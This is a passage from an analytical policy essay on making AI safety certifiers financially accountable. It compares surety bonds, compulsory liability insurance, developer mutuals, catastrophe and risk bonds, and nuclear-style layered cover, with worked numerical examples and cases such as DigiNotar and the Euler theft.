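A worker's bond creates moral hazard for the employer, who can accuse an honest worker of shirking and keep the money. A state that keeps forfeited bonds has a similar temptation. A developer named as the beneficiary of a certifier's bond would have an even stronger one, because it could hide a defect from the certifier, wait for the certificate to prove wrong, and collect. That is reason enough to bar developers from claiming on the bond, except perhaps after proving that they disclosed everything.

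The liquidity problem is that workers and small certifiers don't have the money to post a bond. Shogren and colleagues look at labour-market mechanisms that might help, including trust funds and wages that rise over a career. A certifier could similarly put part of each fee in a trust. If it had ten clients and set aside a quarter of each $2 million annual fee, the trust would hold $15 million by the end of the third year. The certifier wouldn't need starting capital, but it would have almost no bond at the beginning, when it had the least experience.

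The legal restrictions would mostly affect voluntary bonds. If a contract makes someone pay far more than the other side could have lost, courts in common-law countries may treat the payment as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. A certifier that promised $50 million to a customer with at most $1 million to lose might never have to pay most of it. Bauer makes the same point about professionals' pledges, which can't be enforced beyond this limit however much extra capital backs them. A statute that requires the bond and sets its amount could avoid the problem.

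### Proposals for AI

Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for bonds behind AI safety certificates. One of the closest proposals comes from Chainscore Labs, a blockchain consultancy, which argues that AI agents handling money should have bonds held in escrow on a blockchain, so that someone can collect if an agent empties a customer's account by mistake. These bonds would cover the agent's mistakes, not errors in anyone's assessment of the agent.

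AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring liability insurance instead of audits by firms that the developer picks, so that whoever assesses the risk has their own capital at stake. A bond would also put the certifier's own capital at stake, but it keeps the assessor separate from the insurer. This could be useful for systems that insurers don't understand well enough to assess, but a certifier has far less capital than an insurance company.

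Existing accreditation rules contain a weak version of a bond requirement. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires them to have adequate arrangements, such as insurance or reserves, to cover their liabilities. But the standard doesn't set an amount, and a certifier controls its own reserves, so it can spend them or lose them to other creditors.

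### What a bond law would have to settle

The drafters would first have to decide who can claim on the bond. If the law names only a regulator as obligee, victims may have no right to claim when the regulator does nothing. If it names everyone who relied on the certificate, businesses with large financial losses may take most of the money before injured people file claims. The Miller Act deals with competing claimants by requiring two bonds, one for the government and one for subcontractors and suppliers. An AI law could require one bond for injured people and another for customers.

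A certifier could post a separate bond for each certificate or a single bond for all its work. At $50 million per certificate, a certifier with ten clients would need $500 million and one with fifty would need $2.5 billion. A single bond can be much smaller and still deter carelessness. A certifier that is careless with all ten clients saves $5 million and has about a 9.6% chance of at least one successful claim. If the first successful claim takes the whole bond, about $52 million is enough to deter the certifier. With fifty clients, about $63 million is enough.

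These figures assume that the certificates go wrong independently. If the certifier uses the same faulty test for every client, the certificates may all be right or all be wrong. In the extreme case, carelessness still saves $5 million across ten clients, but the certifier has only a 1% chance of losing the bond, so the bond has to be $500 million again. A total bond large enough to deter carelessness may also be far too small to compensate the victims of several certified systems.

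Harm often appears after a certificate has expired. PIP was using unapproved silicone for years before inspectors noticed, and a bond that ended with each annual certificate would not have covered most of the victims. But a longer bond is more expensive. If a certifier renews one client's certificate every year and each $50 million bond lasts for three years after expiry, four bonds totalling $200 million are outstanding at once. Releasing a quarter of each bond every year would reduce this to $125 million. The law should stop a surety from cancelling cover for certificates already issued, since it would most want to cancel just after learning of a problem.

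Until someone refills the bond after a payout, the certifier's other certificates are unbacked, and the certifier has less reason to be careful with new ones. A strict law could suspend the certifier until it restored the full amount, but a firm that has just repaid a surety may never manage that. Suspending its existing certificates as well would punish clients who did nothing wrong and could take many safe systems off the market at once. A better rule would bar new certificates immediately, publicly mark the old ones as unbonded, and give clients a few months to find another certifier.

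When the bond is too small to cover every claim, the order of payment affects how much each victim recovers. Suppose $100 million of the $600 million harm in the example is injuries and the rest is property and financial loss. If everyone shares the $50 million bond in proportion to their losses, each victim gets about 8 cents on the dollar. If injured people are paid first, they get 50 cents on the dollar and the others get nothing from the bond. Paying claims in the order they arrive would be quicker than either method, but it would favour companies with lawyers on staff.

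The law must also specify whether victims collect from the bond before or after they collect from the developer. If they have to wait until the developer's bankruptcy is over, the bond loses its main advantage over a lawsuit. If the bond pays first, the surety may try to take over the victims' claims and collect from the developer's $150 million, which the victims need too. The surety should be able to collect from the developer only once the victims have recovered all their losses, which in this example would never happen.

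## The case for relying on insurers, mutual pools and investors instead

The certifier in the invented example can't put much more than $30 million behind its work, whatever a court or a bond law demands. People who favour insurance therefore want whoever judges how dangerous an AI system is to have far more money than a certifier, and to pay if the judgment is bad. An insurance company could take on this role, developers could insure one another, or investors could put up the money. The government might cover disasters too large for any of them.

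Liability insurance pays what the developer owes. Victims would therefore have to show that the developer was liable, but they would also be spared having to show that the certificate was wrong or that anyone was careless in issuing it.

### Insurance in place of hired certifiers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would require frontier developers to buy liability insurance and would leave the checking to the insurers. In his AI Frontiers essay, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, he argues that an insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates the risk and loses the customer if it overestimates the risk. The insurer can also refuse to continue the cover until the developer fixes a problem. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, and it can do both without knowing which models are safe.

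In the earlier bond example, $500,000 of careful work cut the chance of a disaster by two percentage points but saved the certifier only $200,000 on average. The same work would save an insurer with a $450 million policy an average of $9 million. Even with a $50 million policy, the insurer would save twice what the work cost.

The insurer could assess AI systems with its own staff or hire the firms that now certify them. A hired firm would still have few assets, but its client would want to know about any problems. Weil points out that fire insurers backed the testing organisation UL when it began in 1894, because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay UL, and he thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are mostly the people it could hurt. Much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who aren't the developers' customers, so those customers have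 less reason to demand strict tests.

Policies would run for a year and cover the developer's whole business. A new frontier training run, or a decision to publish a model's weights so that anyone can run it, would require a fresh assessment. This would deal with large changes better than an annual certificate does, though detecting small ones would depend on the insurer's monitoring. Insurers would charge more for systems they couldn't evaluate, so developers could lower their premiums by giving insurers better access.

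#### An older version for company accounts

Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed much the same arrangement for financial audits after the Enron scandal of 2001. Under his financial statement insurance, a company would insure its investors against losses caused by misstatements in its accounts. The insurer would choose and pay the auditor. The company would publish the amount of cover and the premium, so that investors could see what an informed party with money at stake thought of the accounts. Lawrence Cunningham, a law professor, developed the idea in *Choosing Gatekeepers* (2004) as an alternative to suing auditors. No country seems to have adopted it.

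Ronen's insurance would cover the statement, whereas Weil's would cover harm for which the developer is liable. The difference matters to a business that bought a certified AI agent and lost money because the agent was unreliable. The business's contract may leave it with little claim against the developer, in which case the developer's liability insurer would owe it little too. A policy on Ronen's model could pay the business, but someone would have to decide whether the certificate had been wrong.

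#### Pricing without a record of losses

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, and no AI catastrophe has yet produced any. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a history of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors that had never melted down. An insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer cover, and can charge more when it has little evidence. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) adds that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks.

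#### Harm above the policy limit

A more serious objection is that an insurer has no financial interest in reducing harm above its limit. Suppose a precaution would turn a $10 billion disaster into a $1 billion one without making it less likely. The precaution would spare the public $9 billion, but an insurer with a $450 million limit would pay $450 million either way.

Weil accepts that for extreme catastrophes an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. He also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, so that a developer pays for a catastrophe it almost caused. He argues that many precautions, such as better containment during tests, reduce both small and large harms. This is plausible for measures that prevent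 accidents, but less so for ones that only limit damage once an accident has started.

Weil says Congress could connect verification to insurance by amending the FRONTIER Act. Congress would also have to amend the immunity clause, because an insurer that became a licensed IVO might otherwise argue that it was immune from claims on its own policy.

Legislators would also have to decide whether the insurer must still pay victims when the developer has lied to it. PIP's insurer tried to void its policy on this ground, and an insurer could do the same to an AI developer that hid a training run. An AI law would need a rule like the one often found in compulsory motor insurance laws, which stops insurers from using a driver's lies as a defence against injured people's claims.

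### Whether insurers would sell the cover

A law can't make insurers offer the cover it requires developers to seek, and many insurers are trying to reduce their exposure to AI. More than 60 American insurance groups have filed to exclude AI from business policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

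An exclusion as broad as Berkley's could also affect certifiers, since almost every claim about a wrong AI certificate involves the use of AI. If the professional policy in the invented example contained one, the certifier would probably lose its $20 million of cover and have only its own $10 million. (Building certifiers have already had trouble of this kind with their insurers.)

The filings don't quite show that insurers are abandoning AI. AIG, for example, has permission to exclude it but says it has no current plans to do so. CSIS also reports that two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think existing policies are already paying some AI claims and that a separate market will develop, as one did for cyberattacks. The CSIS paper recommends that governments license IVOs, and its sponsor, Fathom, promotes them. That is a reason to be wary of the paper's gloomier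 predictions, though it doesn't make the paper's account of the filings wrong.

The small amount of cover available is a bigger problem than the exclusions. CSIS puts the limits of specialised AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. If Congress required $5 billion of cover next year, developers might find no insurer willing to sell it. Weil would welcome a premium high enough to make a developer slow down, since it would reflect the risk. A halt that happened only because insurers hadn't yet learned to assess AI would be much harder to defend.

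Developers could respond by setting up captives, insurance companies that a business owns to insure itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered this. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition" because the money still belongs to the same group. A law that accepted captives would again leave developers to judge their own systems, with no outside capital at stake.

#### Insurers that carry risk without examining it

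Insurers already carry a good deal of AI risk through "silent" cover, in older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports AIUC's finding that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI. It also reports that some people in the industry consider AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

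Even if 90% is too high, silent cover counts against the view that having money at stake is enough to make insurers look closely. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London insurance market and found that their answers were mostly based on opinion, because insurers collect little data on how customers use AI.

Insurers' record on cyberattacks is discouraging too. CSIS cites a 2025 study in which Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and that their security requirements were shallow and inconsistently enforced. CSIS replies that these insurers had no way to see inside their customers' systems, and that independent verification would provide one. So the insurer would still need a certifier, and if it hired a cheap one in order to offer a cheap policy, the capital it had at risk would do little to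 improve the audit.

### A certificate and an insurance policy from one company

AIUC already combines certification with insurance, covering only companies that hold its AIUC-1 certificate. Its founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, formerly chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched with $15 million of seed funding. CSIS says that AIUC insures each customer for up to $50 million. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

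This is the closest existing arrangement to what Weil describes, but it isn't clear that AIUC, which judges the risk, also carries it. AIUC began with $15 million, so it presumably relies on larger insurers to pay $50 million claims. If it earns mostly fees and commissions, it would lose some reputation and future business over a wrong certificate, much as any other certifier would. The larger insurers should then want to check AIUC's work or make it bear a share of each loss.

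AIUC earns more if more companies want both the certificate and the policy, so it has some reason to keep the standard easy enough for its customers to meet. Cristian Trout, who works at AIUC, raises a similar worry on the Institute for Law & AI blog, asking whether outside verification will devolve into "box-ticking exercises".

Insurance behind a certified agent may not cover every way the agent can fail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC and written with insurers and AI researchers, estimates that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of business use. One defect could therefore cause thousands of claims at once. The report recommends that, for now, insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model and insure the rest. Under such a policy, a customer with a certified, insured agent could have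 no cover when the model inside it behaves dangerously.

Trout and colleagues admit insurers will often struggle to tell whether a loss came from the model or from the way a business set it up. They think cover in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. They also prefer certificates to questionnaires, which policyholders often answer incorrectly. An insurer that uses someone else's certificate becomes a relying party, and a wrong certificate leads it to charge too little.

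Munich Re, a German insurer, sells cover that is closer to a guarantee of an AI system's quality. The insurer and the customer agree on an error rate for a particular use, and the policy pays if the system does worse. This works for a mortgage-screening tool, which makes many decisions that somebody can check, but it would not work for a promise that a model won't help with a rare and enormous cyberattack.

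### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

If ordinary insurers won't provide enough cover, frontier developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026) propose this in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. The mutual would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. The paper criticizes lawsuits because they usually end in settlements written by lawyers, so no expert works out what went wrong.

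In a mutual, the developers would pay. Members typically contribute premiums in advance and may have to add more if claims exceed the fund, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion piece by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged building in brick and paid for better firefighting equipment. Shipowners also insure one another through mutual clubs, and nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers that lack this kind of cover.

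A legislature could create some of the same incentives by changing liability law. Friedman (2025) proposes making AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damage, so that the others pay when the responsible firm can't. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would increase the money available to victims and lead firms to monitor their competitors. AI firms might then choose to form a mutual, as many large American law firms have.

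Sharing losses can also make a member less careful. Suppose five developers share all losses equally, and one of them can save $5 million by skipping a precaution that prevents $10 million of expected harm. It would bear only $2 million of that harm, so it would come out $3 million ahead, while each of the others would bear $2 million. The mutual would have to notice that the precaution was missing, or charge the member more for taking the risk.

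A mutual may be good at judging its members' safety practices, because the members understand frontier models better than most insurers do. But they would probably be much worse at condemning something they all do. If every developer tests its models in badly isolated environments, none of them gains much by calling the practice reckless. Competitors may also refuse to show one another their systems, and a pool with so few members can't spread risk as widely as a pool of thousands of homeowners can.

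The certifier would presumably work for the mutual, so a developer couldn't shop around for a lenient one. But the certifier's only important client would then be the whole industry. It may have to close if it loses the mutual's business, whereas an independent certifier that loses one developer can look for another.

### Money from investors

Investors can provide capital when insurers don't want to risk their own. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) borrows the idea from catastrophe bonds, which insurers have used since the 1990s to pass on losses from hurricanes and earthquakes. Such bonds work differently from the surety bonds discussed earlier. Investors put money into an escrow account at the start, and it goes to victims if a defined disaster happens. Otherwise, the investors get it back with interest paid by the developer.

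Because all the money is in the account from the start, victims don't depend on an insurer that may fail, as several insurers of mortgage securities did in 2008. But investors need a clear definition of the disaster. Papyshev and colleagues would let each developer write its own, because they think outsiders can't list in advance all the ways an AI system might go wrong. Independent auditors would rate the developer's safety practices and its definition, and investors would use the ratings to decide how much interest to demand.

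#### How the interest rate depends on the risk

In the model, an investor with one unit of money can buy a safe asset that pays back r or an AI risk bond that pays back R. If the trigger occurs, the bond pays the investor nothing. The investor thinks this has a probability of q, and gets utility 1 − e^(−aw) from wealth w, where a larger a means a stronger dislike of risk. Investors move money between the two assets until both are equally attractive:

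(1 − q)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

Solving for R gives the return that the bond has to offer:

R = (1/a) × ln[(1 − q) / (e^(−ar) − q)]

The probability q depends on what investors believe about the AI system's total effect on the world, which can be good or bad. They expect an average effect μ, with s measuring their uncertainty, and the bond is triggered if the effect is at or below a negative threshold τ. The model assumes a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution, so:

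q = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

With r = 1.04, a = 1, μ = 0, s = 1 and τ = −3.9, the chance of a payout is about 2% and R is 1.078, so the investor wants 7.8% interest, compared with 4% on the safe asset. If uncertainty s rises by a quarter, the chance of a payout rises to 4.2% and the interest rate to 12.4%. A developer that reduces this uncertainty by helping investors understand its system can therefore borrow more cheaply.

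The result depends heavily on a, which nobody has measured for AI. With a = 3 instead of 1, the original bond would have to pay about 23%. The model also assumes that the investor puts everything into either the safe asset or one bond. Real investors would buy a small amount of each bond and probably accept less interest.

A bigger problem is how the trigger is defined. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand more interest if the definition is weak. Investors may do so if it is vague, but a clear definition that almost nothing satisfies makes them less likely to lose their money, so the developer can pay them less interest. If the developer lowers τ from −3.9 to −6, the formula gives an interest rate of about 4.5% instead of 7.8%, and victims are about an eighth as likely to receive anything. A law that required these bonds should therefore set the trigger, or let someone who represents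 victims negotiate it.

If an auditor's rating was too favourable, investors in the bonds would lose money but the auditor would not. Papyshev and colleagues suggest choosing auditors by rotation, banning them from consulting for the developers they rate, and having an oversight board review some reports, with penalties for bias or incompetence. These are sensible rules for any certifier, but they wouldn't make the auditor share the investors' losses.

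#### Catastrophe bonds for extreme risks

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) offers a related proposal focused on extreme harm. A developer would set up a separate company to hold investors' money and would make yearly payments to the investors. An independent Catastrophic Risk Index would rate developers' safety, and those with worse ratings would pay more. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, according to AI Frontiers' profile *Daniel Reti*, so he might benefit from a market that needs such ratings.

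Reti and Weil guess that a bond would lose an average of 2% of its money a year. Investors also want an extra return for taking on risks that are hard to model, which Reti and Weil estimate at four to six times the expected loss. The developer would have to cover both, paying 10% to 14% of the cover every year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could reach between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

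They are less willing than Papyshev and colleagues to settle on one kind of trigger for payment. A court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources, is faster but may be a poor guide to the harm done. The World Bank's pandemic bonds used triggers of this kind, such as the size and spread of an outbreak. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a fixed total, but this would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful. They suggest that a measurable event could freeze the money until a court decides who is liable.

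Hurricanes rarely move the stock market, which is a large part of why investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds. An AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall just as investors in AI catastrophe bonds lost their money. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. They also say that if the bonds didn't sell at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might, but investors could also stay away because they didn't understand the trigger or didn't trust the index.

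### Layers of cover on the nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides cover for American nuclear accidents in layers. Each large power reactor site must have $500 million of private insurance, an amount in force since January 2024. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess, paying up to about $158 million per reactor, at most about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, this second layer comes to about $15 billion, though it could take more than six years to collect in full.

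For large commercial reactors, the Act caps liability at the sum of the two layers and leaves Congress to decide whether to provide more. After the most serious accidents, operators must also give up many of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. An AI law that copied only the insurance would help victims much less, because they would still have to prove that the developer was negligent.

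The shared layer gives reactor owners a reason to watch one another. According to aashishreddy, a personal blog, the industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, emerged partly because operators realised that another operator's negligence could cost them money. The insurers' pool also sends engineers to look for ways to prevent losses.

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes three layers of cover for frontier AI: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for the rarest and largest ones. CSIS describes an arrangement sketched in a report by Trout and colleagues, with roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. CSIS wants government money to be used only after the industry's, so that developers keep a stake in preventing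 disasters.

Copying the nuclear scheme would be hard because there are so few frontier developers. If five of them had to fill a $20 billion pool, each would owe up to $4 billion, about 25 times what the Act can demand for one reactor. The largest could probably pay this, but the disaster might damage the whole industry just when the payments were due. CSIS adds that reactors are in known places under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of products and processes. A law would have to define which losses count as one AI disaster. Merck, a drug company, spent years in court with its insurers over a similar question, whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake.

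*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against the largest risks and charge each developer a fee based on how dangerous it is. The government would estimate the danger by surveying experts, including the developers. A scoring method called Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted, which under certain assumptions makes honesty the best strategy. The survey would replace the certifier in judging the largest risks, and taxpayers would bear the loss if the experts were wrong.

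An AI law that copied Price-Anderson would do little to hold a certifier to account. Price-Anderson's insurance covers anyone legally responsible for a nuclear accident, including the plant's suppliers and engineers. This is good for victims, who don't have to work out which company to sue. But under an AI version, the developer's insurance and the industry pool would also pay the damages that a careless certifier owed. The law could fix this by letting the pool recover some of the money from a grossly careless certifier.

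### The invented example with insurance

The table applies compulsory insurance and a layered scheme to the $600 million of harm in the invented example. The $50 million policy is the largest that CSIS reports for specialised AI cover, and the $300 million policy matches OpenAI's reported limit. The layered scheme has $500 million of private insurance and a pool that five developers fund equally. In every row the developer is liable, the policy covers the harm, and nobody sues the certifier.

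| Scheme | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Other developers pay | Victims go without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory insurance, $50 million limit | $50 million | $150 million | Nothing | $400 million |
| Compulsory insurance, $300 million limit | $300 million | $150 million | Nothing | $150 million |
| Layered scheme | $500 million | $20 million | $80 million | Nothing |

Before any lawsuit, a $50 million policy leaves the victims with the same shortfall as a $50 million surety bond. But the insurer would pay no matter which of the honest mistakes had made the certificate wrong, and would pay even if the certificate had been right. If the developer had lied to the insurer and the law let it refuse to pay, the shortfall in the first two rows would return to $450 million.

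The layered scheme pays the victims in full, but the developer that caused the harm loses only $20 million, apart from its premiums. Without insurance it would have lost $150 million. For this reason, Weil wants policyholders to keep a share of their losses. If the developer had to pay the first $100 million, it would owe $120 million in all, the insurer would pay $400 million, and the victims would still be paid in full.

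An insurer that had paid out hundreds of millions of dollars would want to recover some of it from a careless certifier it had hired. If the certifier used terms like SGS's, the insurer would recover at most $20,000. An insurer that orders many audits could probably negotiate better terms, and it could hire a different certifier next time.

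## Can a wrong certificate be told apart from bad luck?

An insurer that wants to recover money from a certifier has to show that the certificate was wrong. Victims suing the certifier, a regulator seeking to revoke its licence and anyone claiming on its bond usually have to show this too. This is often hard, because most certificates amount to a claim that the risk is low, and unlikely accidents happen. If a certifier puts the yearly chance of serious harm at 1% and the system does serious harm within a year, the certifier may have made a mistake, or it may have been right and the victims unlucky.

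If certifiers must pay whether they made a mistake or just had bad luck, good certifiers will raise their fees or leave. But requiring strong proof of a mistake lets most bad certifiers keep their money.

### How much an accident proves

Suppose certifiers have approved 1,000 AI systems under a standard that allows at most a 1% yearly chance of serious harm. For 900 of the systems, the chance is 1%. The other 100 certificates are wrong, and the chance is 10%. Over a year, about nine of the correctly certified systems and about ten of the wrongly certified ones will cause serious harm.

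An accident therefore raises the chance that a certificate was wrong from 10% to about 53%, which is ample reason to investigate. But a bond that paid after every accident would make nearly half its payments on certificates that were right, and none on the 90 wrong certificates whose systems happened to have no accident that year.

A certifier's whole record is better evidence. Suppose a certifier has issued 100 certificates, each for a system with a stated 1% yearly chance of serious harm. If the certificates are right and accidents are independent, one accident a year is expected, with a 37% chance of none and about a 2% chance of four or more. A bond that paid from the fourth accident would rarely punish a good certifier, but it would also miss most of the bad ones. Even if the true risk were 3%, three times the stated risk, there would be a 65% chance of fewer than four accidents in a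 year.

The table shows the trade-off for a bond that pays after a set number of accidents in a year.

| Accidents needed | Chance of paying if the true risk is 1% | Chance of not paying if the true risk is 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63% | 5% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 8% | 42% |
| 4 | 2% | 65% |

Real certifiers would do worse than this, for two reasons. Few will have 100 clients. A certifier with ten would need a decade to build the same record, and by then nobody would be using the systems it certified at the start. Accidents can also share a cause, since most business agents run on models from a few companies. Suppose the 100 systems fall into 20 groups of five, and each group has a 1% chance each year of failing together. The expected number of accidents is still one a year, but the chance of four or more rises from 2% to 18%, even though every certificate is right.

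Counting accidents is nearly useless for checking whether a certifier has judged the risk of catastrophe correctly. Suppose it put each client's yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 when the chance was really 1 in 1,000. Its 100 clients would then have about one catastrophe every ten years, and nobody should wait for one to find out that the estimate was ten times too low.

### Five possible triggers

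A bond could instead pay when an inspector proves that the certifier broke its procedure, when a new test contradicts the certificate, when a measurement passes a threshold, or when a panel or court rules that the certificate was wrong. Under any of these rules, the bond can pay when the certificate was right or fail to pay when it was wrong.

| Trigger | Pays on a right certificate if | Fails to pay on a wrong certificate if |
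| --- | --- | --- |
| Proven breach of procedure | The certifier skipped a step that would have changed nothing | The certifier took every step and the methods were too weak |
| Contradicting retest | The retest gives a false alarm, or the system has changed since | The retest has the same blind spot, or nobody orders one |
| Any serious incident | A sound system has a rare accident | No accident happens before the bond ends |
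| Measured threshold | The number rises for some unrelated reason | The harm is of a kind that nobody counts, or stays below the line |
| Ruling by a panel or court | The judges are wise after the event | The evidence is missing, or claimants give up first |

Breach of procedure is narrower than negligence, because the inspector compares the certifier's work with a written list and doesn't have to decide what a careful certifier would have done. Financial audit gives some idea of how often inspectors might find such a breach. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audit firms, estimated that in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board picks riskier audits, and it stresses that such a finding doesn't mean the accounts were wrong; most of them probably weren't. If a bond paid out for every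 such breach, certifiers would mostly be fined for bad work that had hurt nobody. That could be sensible, but the fine should then be small.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit whose standards the government would approve and which could revoke auditors' accreditation. It could rule that an auditor had breached procedure without waiting for a disaster.

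A retest can lead to many mistaken payouts when most certificates are right, even though it looks more direct. If a retest exposes 70% of the 100 wrong certificates in the earlier example of 1,000, and wrongly contradicts 5% of the 900 right ones, it would contradict 70 wrong certificates and 45 right ones. About two payouts in five would then be mistakes. Requiring a second failed retest would cut the mistaken payouts to about two and still expose 49 of the 100 wrong certificates. This works only if the errors of the two tests are independent, so the second result adds little if both teams use the same questions.

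The retesters also need the system as it was when the certifier approved it, so the developer would have to keep a copy, with its tools and filters. The contract has to specify which testing methods count. Suppose a system is certified in 2026, and in 2028 a team brings out a dangerous ability using prompting techniques that nobody had in 2026. A certificate that the system lacked that ability was wrong, though the error was honest, but a certificate that it passed the 2026 tests was still right. Certifiers will prefer the second wording, and a customer who doesn't read closely may not notice the difference.

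A panel can weigh all the evidence together, including evidence that nobody foresaw when drafting the bond. But it will also know that an accident happened, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was.

### Web certificates

Web security is probably the best case for an automatic trigger. When someone visits their bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site's encryption key belongs to whoever controls the domain name. The site's owner usually gets the certificate from the authority, and visitors rely on it without paying. An authority mis-issues a certificate when it gives one to somebody who doesn't control the domain. If an authority has signed a certificate for google.com that Google never asked for, there is very little room to dispute that the certificate was wrong.

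In July 2011 an intruder in the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, created a certificate that worked for any Google site. Somebody used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted 531 fraudulent certificates and around 300,000 affected internet addresses, nearly all of them Iranian. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July but didn't tell the public. At the end of August, an Iranian Gmail user reported a browser warning. The browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September.

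Once someone saw the certificate, it took almost no time to prove the mistake. But there seems to be no record of DigiNotar compensating any of the people whose email the intruder could have read, and it would be hard to put a monetary value on what some of them risked.

#### Insurance rules and warranties

Browser makers and certificate authorities set rules together in the CA/Browser Forum. For "extended validation" certificates, which involve a check on the company behind the site, the forum's guidelines have long required authorities to carry at least $5 million of professional liability insurance and $2 million of general liability insurance, with an exception for very large firms. An authority could not limit its liability to less than $2,000 for each customer or relying party per certificate. For ordinary certificates, an authority could disclaim liability if it had followed the forum's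 requirements and its own published practices. The forum in effect made liability depend on whether the authority had breached procedure, even though anyone in this field can check whether the certificate itself was wrong.

The choice matters when an attacker briefly hijacks a domain's traffic and passes the authority's checks. The authority has done everything right but issued a false certificate, and a visitor who loses money can find that nobody owes them anything.

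Authorities also advertised warranties, often of $1 million or more, but there is no well-documented case of one paying a website's visitor. The terms explain much of this. A visitor typically had to lose money in an online payment to an impostor who held a mis-issued certificate, and the limit per person was far below the advertised figure. Fraudsters rarely need a mis-issued certificate, because they can register a domain that looks like a bank's and get a correct certificate for it. The lack of well-documented payouts is therefore weak evidence that the authorities were careful.

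#### Automatic payouts

Matsumoto and Reischuk (2017), in *IKP*, proposed making the payment automatic:

1. The owner of a domain publishes rules for its certificates in a form that software can read, such as a list of the authorities allowed to issue them.
2. An authority sells the owner a policy that fixes what it will pay if a certificate breaks the rules. A program on the Ethereum blockchain holds the money.
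3. Anyone who finds a suspicious certificate can submit it to the program, with a small fee that discourages pointless reports.
4. The program compares the certificate with the rules. If the certificate breaks them, the program pays the domain's owner and the finder.

Paying whoever finds a wrong certificate would be a good idea for any bond. Web security also has public logs that help people find them. Since April 2018, Google's Chrome browser has accepted newly issued certificates only if they appear in these logs, where domain owners can look for ones they didn't request. In 2015, Google found in the logs a test certificate for google.com that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had created without permission.

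No major browser maker or authority seems to have adopted IKP. The bigger limitation for AI is that IKP's program only has to check simple facts, such as whether an authority's name is on a list, and nobody can write an equivalent list to check the claim that a model "does not help with cyberattacks".

### The Euler theft

Checking software for flaws is closer to checking an AI system. Euler was a lending service that ran on Ethereum through programs called smart contracts. The crypto firm Sherlock audited those contracts and also covered Euler's users against theft, which Euler announced as a "$10M collaboration". Sherlock therefore stood to lose its own money and its investors' money if it missed a flaw that led to a theft.

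On 13 March 2023 a thief stole $197 million from Euler by exploiting a function added the year before. The function didn't check whether users could still cover their loans, and a reviewer working for Sherlock had approved it. By the next day Sherlock had agreed to a $4.5 million claim, 2.3% of the amount stolen, and had paid $3.3 million of the claim, according to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023). Sherlock said it was the first crypto auditor to pay back millions for a flaw it had missed.

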